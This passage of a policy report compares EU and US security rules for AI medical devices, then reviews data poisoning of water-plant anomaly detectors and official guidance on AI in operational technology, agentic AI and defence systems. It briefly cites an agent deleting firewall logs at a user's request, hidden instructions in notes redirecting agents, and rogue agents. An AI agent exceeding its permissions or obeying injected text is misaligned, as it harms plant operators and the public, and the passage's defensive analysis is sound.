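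The last three also happen without an attacker, and the draft treats them as security problems only when someone causes or exploits them. The EU's list has fewer named attacks, although "model flaws" could cover much of the difference.

Under the draft, manufacturers should add AI threats to their ordinary security documents and explain why their tests suit the model's risks. They should also describe how they use access controls, encryption and the removal of identifying details to prevent data leaks. At a minimum, the tests should include penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzz testing is unlikely to reveal much about evasion, because a subtly altered brain scan is still a well-formed file. The draft does not call for measuring the model's accuracy under a stated attack, which is the measure researchers use.

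Some of the suggested controls also fit the threats poorly. The draft recommends watermarking against attacks that use forged data to cause overfitting or bias, though it describes a watermark as a way to prove ownership of a model. Its advice on adversarial training and differential privacy is more useful. It recommends that the manufacturer explain how it handled the loss of accuracy that either method can cause. The stroke company in the earlier example would therefore have to defend its choice to the FDA as well as to its notified body.

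### The two systems compared

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | From August 2028, proof of appropriate measures against attacks, including those specific to AI | Vulnerability plan, security processes and list of software components |
| Who checks it | A notified body | The FDA |
| Updates | A significant design change ends the exemption for older products | The law requires patches, and some changes need a new application |
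| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days under the device rules, or 10 if a patient dies | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | Refusal of the application, court action, claims for false statements |

US law is more specific about repairs. The manufacturer must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. This works well for ordinary software faults, but fixing a model may require retraining, which takes longer. The FDA describes a patch as a change to the device's code, and it is unclear whether new weights would count.

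Under the same guidance, the FDA treats a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cyber security if the software's structure and connections stay the same, so an application for such a change can include much less security documentation. This looks mistaken for machine learning models, because retraining can introduce poisoned data or make a model easier to fool even if the software's connections don't change. The FDA keeps some protection by considering known security concerns for every type of change.

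A manufacturer can also agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such plans for AI devices. If the stroke company expects to retrain its model every year on new scans, it can describe the method and the tests beforehand and avoid a new application each time. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale, which applies if the notified body saw the planned changes during the original assessment.

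Monitoring could reveal an attack that nobody noticed at first. The AI Act requires a monitoring plan for every high-risk system, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. The FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for 510(k) products, although manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. If an attack makes the software miss a stroke, the miss looks like an ordinary error, so reporting in both the EU and the US depends on somebody suspecting the software.

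The table's figure for EU fines comes from *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* in the compliance database myctrl.tools. In the US, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits failing to maintain secure processes or supply patches, and violations can lead to injunctions or prosecution. This provision does not cover the vulnerability plan or the bill of materials, but the FDA can enforce those requirements by refusing the application. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) links the device requirements to the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. The stroke company could face such a case if it sold the software to a veterans' hospital while hiding a serious security failing.

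### Objections about cost and overlap

Manufacturers object mainly to doing the same work twice. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations called the FDA's draft AI guidance at least somewhat redundant with the agency's existing guidance. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* counts 48 submissions and reports that some submitters questioned whether the draft should cover all AI or only its more advanced forms.

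The complaint is partly justified for the sections on general software. It is less justified for security, because the FDA's main cybersecurity guidance applies to devices with AI but gives little advice on poisoning or evasion. A manufacturer could follow that guidance carefully and protect the device's connection to the hospital, but still have no defence against corrupted training data.

The EU gave makers of industrial machinery more relief than makers of medical devices. The Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes the result for medical devices as only a partial compromise. The EU says the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because the Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.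 But it concedes that delays in standards and national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Besides the possible exemptions, the Omnibus extends simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized companies. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on reducing the compliance burden. A company designing stroke software now has to decide what to build before it knows which duties will remain, and may pay for work that later proves unnecessary.

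### Objections that the rules are vague or late

Other critics think the rules contain too few requirements that can be checked. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in Article 15 and, drawing on machine learning research, difficulties in implementing it. They call for closer agreement between legal and research terminology. An attacker or an innocent change in the data can cause the same wrong answer, as they point out, so a manufacturer needs to know which tests count towards robustness and which towards cybersecurity.

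Article 15 also sets no minimum score and no standard attack to test against, so two products could comply with very different levels of protection, as they could under ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks. The harmonised standard, prEN 18282, may be the right place for such detail, but it will fill the gap only if it is specific enough and the Commission cites it in time.

The timing is harder to defend. The AI Act's security requirements will not apply to new medical devices until four years after the Act entered into force in August 2024, and unchanged older devices may never have to meet them. The EU justifies the delay by arguing that enforcing duties without standards or working authorities would raise costs and lead countries to apply the rules differently. Until then, the EU's device rules require general information security. The US has had enforceable security duties since 2023,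 but its guidance on AI-specific attacks is still a draft that manufacturers do not have to follow.

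## Power, water and industrial plants: official advice on AI and agents

A waterworks can use machine learning to detect tampering with its equipment. The detector learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm when new ones differ too much. Operators often retrain such detectors on recent plant data because equipment wears and demand changes. An attacker who can falsify that data may be able to change what the detector treats as normal. NIST cites research in which false readings from a sensor trained a detector to ignore a later attack.

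*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests such attacks on data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. In some of the modelled attacks, a tank's level sensor reports too little water, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. Poisoning the detector stops it from flagging the abnormal readings.

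### Protecting the detector

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each moment t, the software finds r_t, the largest gap between any reading and its reconstruction. It raises an alarm when

min(r_{t−W}, …, r_t) > τ,

which means that every gap over the last W steps exceeds the threshold τ. A single odd reading therefore does not cause an alarm. Only readings that cause no alarm go into the next round of training, so an attacker has to change them gradually.

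Kravchik and colleagues tested three ways to make poisoning harder. One was to lower the threshold τ, which they normally set at 0.2 for readings scaled to a range of width 1. At 0.1, the attacker needed more false data, and many attempts failed. On this dataset τ could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms, but the data covered only eleven days at one small plant. A real waterworks has storms, repairs and seasonal demand, so it would probably need a higher threshold.

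Another defence is to have the detector reconstruct longer sequences of readings. With sequences of two readings, one poisoning method succeeded for all seven attacks the researchers chose, using between 1 and 11 batches of false data. With sequences of 30, it failed for one attack and needed between 5 and 39 batches for the others. The detector's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of 30.

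The operator can also run both a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector and act on an alarm from either. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 batches to hide an attack of a certain size from the short-sequence detector alone, 5 to hide it from the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 to hide it from both.

These measures slow attackers but may not stop them. In the tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could teach the detector to accept almost any attack, although staff are more likely to notice a long campaign. The experiments assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of detector, concluded that it resists poisoning better than malware detectors and image classifiers do, so the size of the threat is uncertain.

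Some common defences work less well against this attack than against others. NIST groups it with attacks that ruin a model's general performance, which operators can usually detect by monitoring the model's scores. However, the poisoned detector would still score well on normal data, because it behaves normally there. A provenance record would correctly show that the readings came from the plant's own sensor, but not that they were false. NIST also describes a filter in which several models, each trained on part of the data, vote on which examples to discard. False readings that change slowly over months may be in every part, so the vote could miss them.

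A more useful test would be to replay recorded attacks against each retrained version before it goes into use. If the new version misses an overflow attack that the old one caught, the operator can keep the old one and look for the cause. The test can reveal only poisoning that hides attacks similar to the recorded ones.

The operator can also add a check that never learns. If water flows into a tank at rate Q_in and out at rate Q_out, and the tank has floor area A, the level should change at the rate

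(Q_in − Q_out) / A.

If a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres takes in 100 cubic metres an hour and releases 80, its level should rise by 40 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor shows no rise, either an instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. The detector in the study also received flow readings, but retraining on false data could teach it to accept a mismatch. A fixed formula can't be retrained this way. The check fails if the attacker also controls the flow meters. Kravchik and colleagues consider that realistic, because related sensors often share a location and a supplier. A separate float switch that cuts off the pump would still work.

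### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

Engineers call the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes operational technology, or OT. The main official advice on using AI with it is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together. Unlike the rules for medical devices, it is voluntary. It sets out four principles:

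1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to use it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and control the data and suppliers involved.
3. Establish governance and testing.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA advises operators to consider established tools before AI, which adds complexity and new routes of attack. In its worked example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, to judge whether the system is worth having. A waterworks doing the same exercise might decide that a float switch and a flow calculation protect its tanks well enough, and use machine learning only to find patterns across many sensors.

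The agencies give their strongest warning about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can produce made-up facts and may not be reliable enough. The agencies expect plants to use language models mainly in business offices, perhaps on exported plant data, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. The warning does not rule out the waterworks' detector, because it is a predictive model. But CISA also advises limiting any AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

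CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends readings out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Where data must cross into the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer. An intruder who took over a detector outside the plant network could not then use the link to reach the pumps. One-way transfer does not protect against poisoning, because false sensor readings travel in the permitted direction. It also prevents the detector from closing a valve by itself, and alerting a person to do so takes longer.

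When AI adjusts equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. CISA therefore recommends setting points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the plant's state. That person needs independent information, because an operator who sees only the falsified water level will approve filling the tank. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments or their own senses, which here could mean going to look at the tank.

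Operators should also decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they switch it off, and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. If the waterworks' detector failed the replay test, for instance, staff could go back to fixed alarms and read the levels by hand. CISA warns that reliance on AI may erode the skills staff need to do this.

Some suppliers now build AI into industrial equipment, so a plant may acquire it without requesting it. CISA wants contracts to specify what the AI features do, where the models run, and how the supplier may use the plant's data. Buyers should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and should be able to switch off AI features themselves. Suppliers should tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. It would help the waterworks to add a clause on who decides when to retrain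 the detector and which data to use.

The guidance is weaker on retraining. CISA advises operators to keep updating models with new plant data to improve accuracy, but the attacker in the water example exploits this process. It recommends considering data poisoning when assessing threats, but gives no specific method for checking new readings before training. It also suggests plants can move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as they gain experience. Keeping the fixed limits as well seems wiser, since poisoned training data cannot change them.

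### The 2026 guidance on agents

Agents raise further problems because they plan and act with little supervision. CISA (2026) announced joint advice on them on 1 May, from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which takes its short name from Australia's cyber security centre, divides the risks into five categories and gives an example of each:

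| Risk | The agencies' example | Some of the recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to approve payments | Minimum permissions |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | A fresh check for every request |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to | Explicit prohibitions, human approval |
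| Structural | One agent's false output spreads to others that trust it | Isolation, checks on outputs |
| Accountability | Several agents produce a wrong result and nobody can tell which one caused it | Shared audit logs |

Suppose the waterworks wants an agent to investigate the detector's alarms, search maintenance records and suggest new pump settings. ASD's ACSC recommends listing each agent in a registry and giving it its own cryptographic identity. The plant's systems should refuse any agent not in the registry. Agents should not share credentials, and credentials should be short-lived so that a stolen one soon stops working.

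The agencies suggest giving separate agents the permissions to read information, coordinate work and take action. For example, an agent that reads maintenance notes would have no access to the pumps, so instructions hidden in a note could not make it change the pump settings. No agent should be able to change its own permissions.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The waterworks should probably also require approval for dismissing an alarm. If readings from dismissed alarms can go into the training data, an attacker could poison the detector by deceiving the agent into dismissing alarms.

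If agents proposed 300 actions in a 12-hour shift and a person needed two minutes to check and approve each one, that would take ten hours. For moderately important actions, the agencies would accept approval by several agents instead. This saves time, but agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake.

Logs should cover the agents' tool calls, memory and decisions as well as inputs and outputs, and agents should not be able to write to the logs. The agencies concede that such logs can become huge and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

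The guidance is inconsistent about which tasks agents may do. Its introduction says organisations should "only" use agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while its conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk ones. The conclusion's wording fits the rest of the document better, because the advice on approving high-impact actions would otherwise have little purpose. Under either wording, the waterworks' agent could start by searching records and drafting reports, but would not yet change pump settings.

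Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The waterworks can correct a bad report but cannot recall over-chlorinated water that has left the plant. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October 2026 NIST, CISA and NSA added ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents.

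### Defence systems

The US Defense Department has more power to enforce its advice, because its systems need formal authorisation before they operate. Under its guide to AI cyber security (DoD, 2025), the system that runs a model needs authorisation, but the model itself does not. The application should include evidence about the model's source, training, security scans and test results. If the team cannot fix a serious weakness, the responsible official must either refuse authorisation or justify the remaining risk in writing.

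The guide deals with retraining more directly than the civilian guidance does. Teams should define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into use, and treat the choice of when a model stops learning as a decision about operational risk. In the water example, someone would have to justify letting the detector learn from live data at all. The department also requires monitoring, and anyone who goes without it must document why. AI in weapons must also meet a separate policy on autonomy.

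Two months after the guide appeared, the department announced a replacement for the risk framework the guide is based on. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) quotes the department's criticism that the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says the new framework is built around automation, continuous monitoring and resilience. Its chief information officer (DoD CIO) still lists the AI guide among current resources.

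### Too cautious or too late?

The best argument for more automation is that attackers already use it. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports a CISA alert of 30 November about attack tools built on AI agents. The tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. According to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, CISA now wants organisations to contain such intrusions faster. Requiring human approval for every step makes this hard, since an attack could be over before anyone approves the response.

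Industry groups and security specialists also see benefits of AI for defenders. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition asks the US government to make it easier to use AI defences in industrial plants. Experts interviewed for Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) say AI gives defenders new ways to protect equipment that has always been difficult to secure.

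Others worry that companies are moving too fast. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes early deployments of agents that make decisions in mining and at battery, solar and wind farms. It attributes the hurry to chief executives, boards and investors who want lower costs and higher productivity. ClearanceJobs quotes CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, as saying that AI's promise "must be matched with vigilance".

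The two sides are partly talking about different uses. One mainly wants AI to defend networks, while the other fears AI that runs the physical process. Automatically disconnecting an office laptop does little harm if the alarm was false, but disconnecting a pump controller could interrupt the water supply. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An operator could use this classification to approve quick, reversible responses in advance and require human approval for the rest.

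### How far operators follow the advice

Surveys suggest that interest in AI far exceeds its use. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for industrial cyber security, but only 7.9 per cent had deployed it for several purposes. Nozomi sells security products for industrial plants and co-sponsored the survey. Takepoint Research, which carried out the survey, calls governance "immature" in its *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026*. In a separate survey of critical infrastructure organisations, 36 per cent used AI to automate their response to incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. These figures don't measure whether organisations follow the agencies' advice.

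Many operators have not taken precautions far simpler than one-way data transfer. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were on the internet when they should not have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. One-way data transfer does little for a plant whose controllers anyone can reach online. The OT Cyber Coalition wants CISA to issue binding rules, but only for equipment that federal agencies own, which would leave out city waterworks.

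Manual fallback also looks weak in practice. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (cited in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Some of the others could probably keep part of their service going, but a waterworks that had to switch off compromised automation for a week could not count on running normally by hand.
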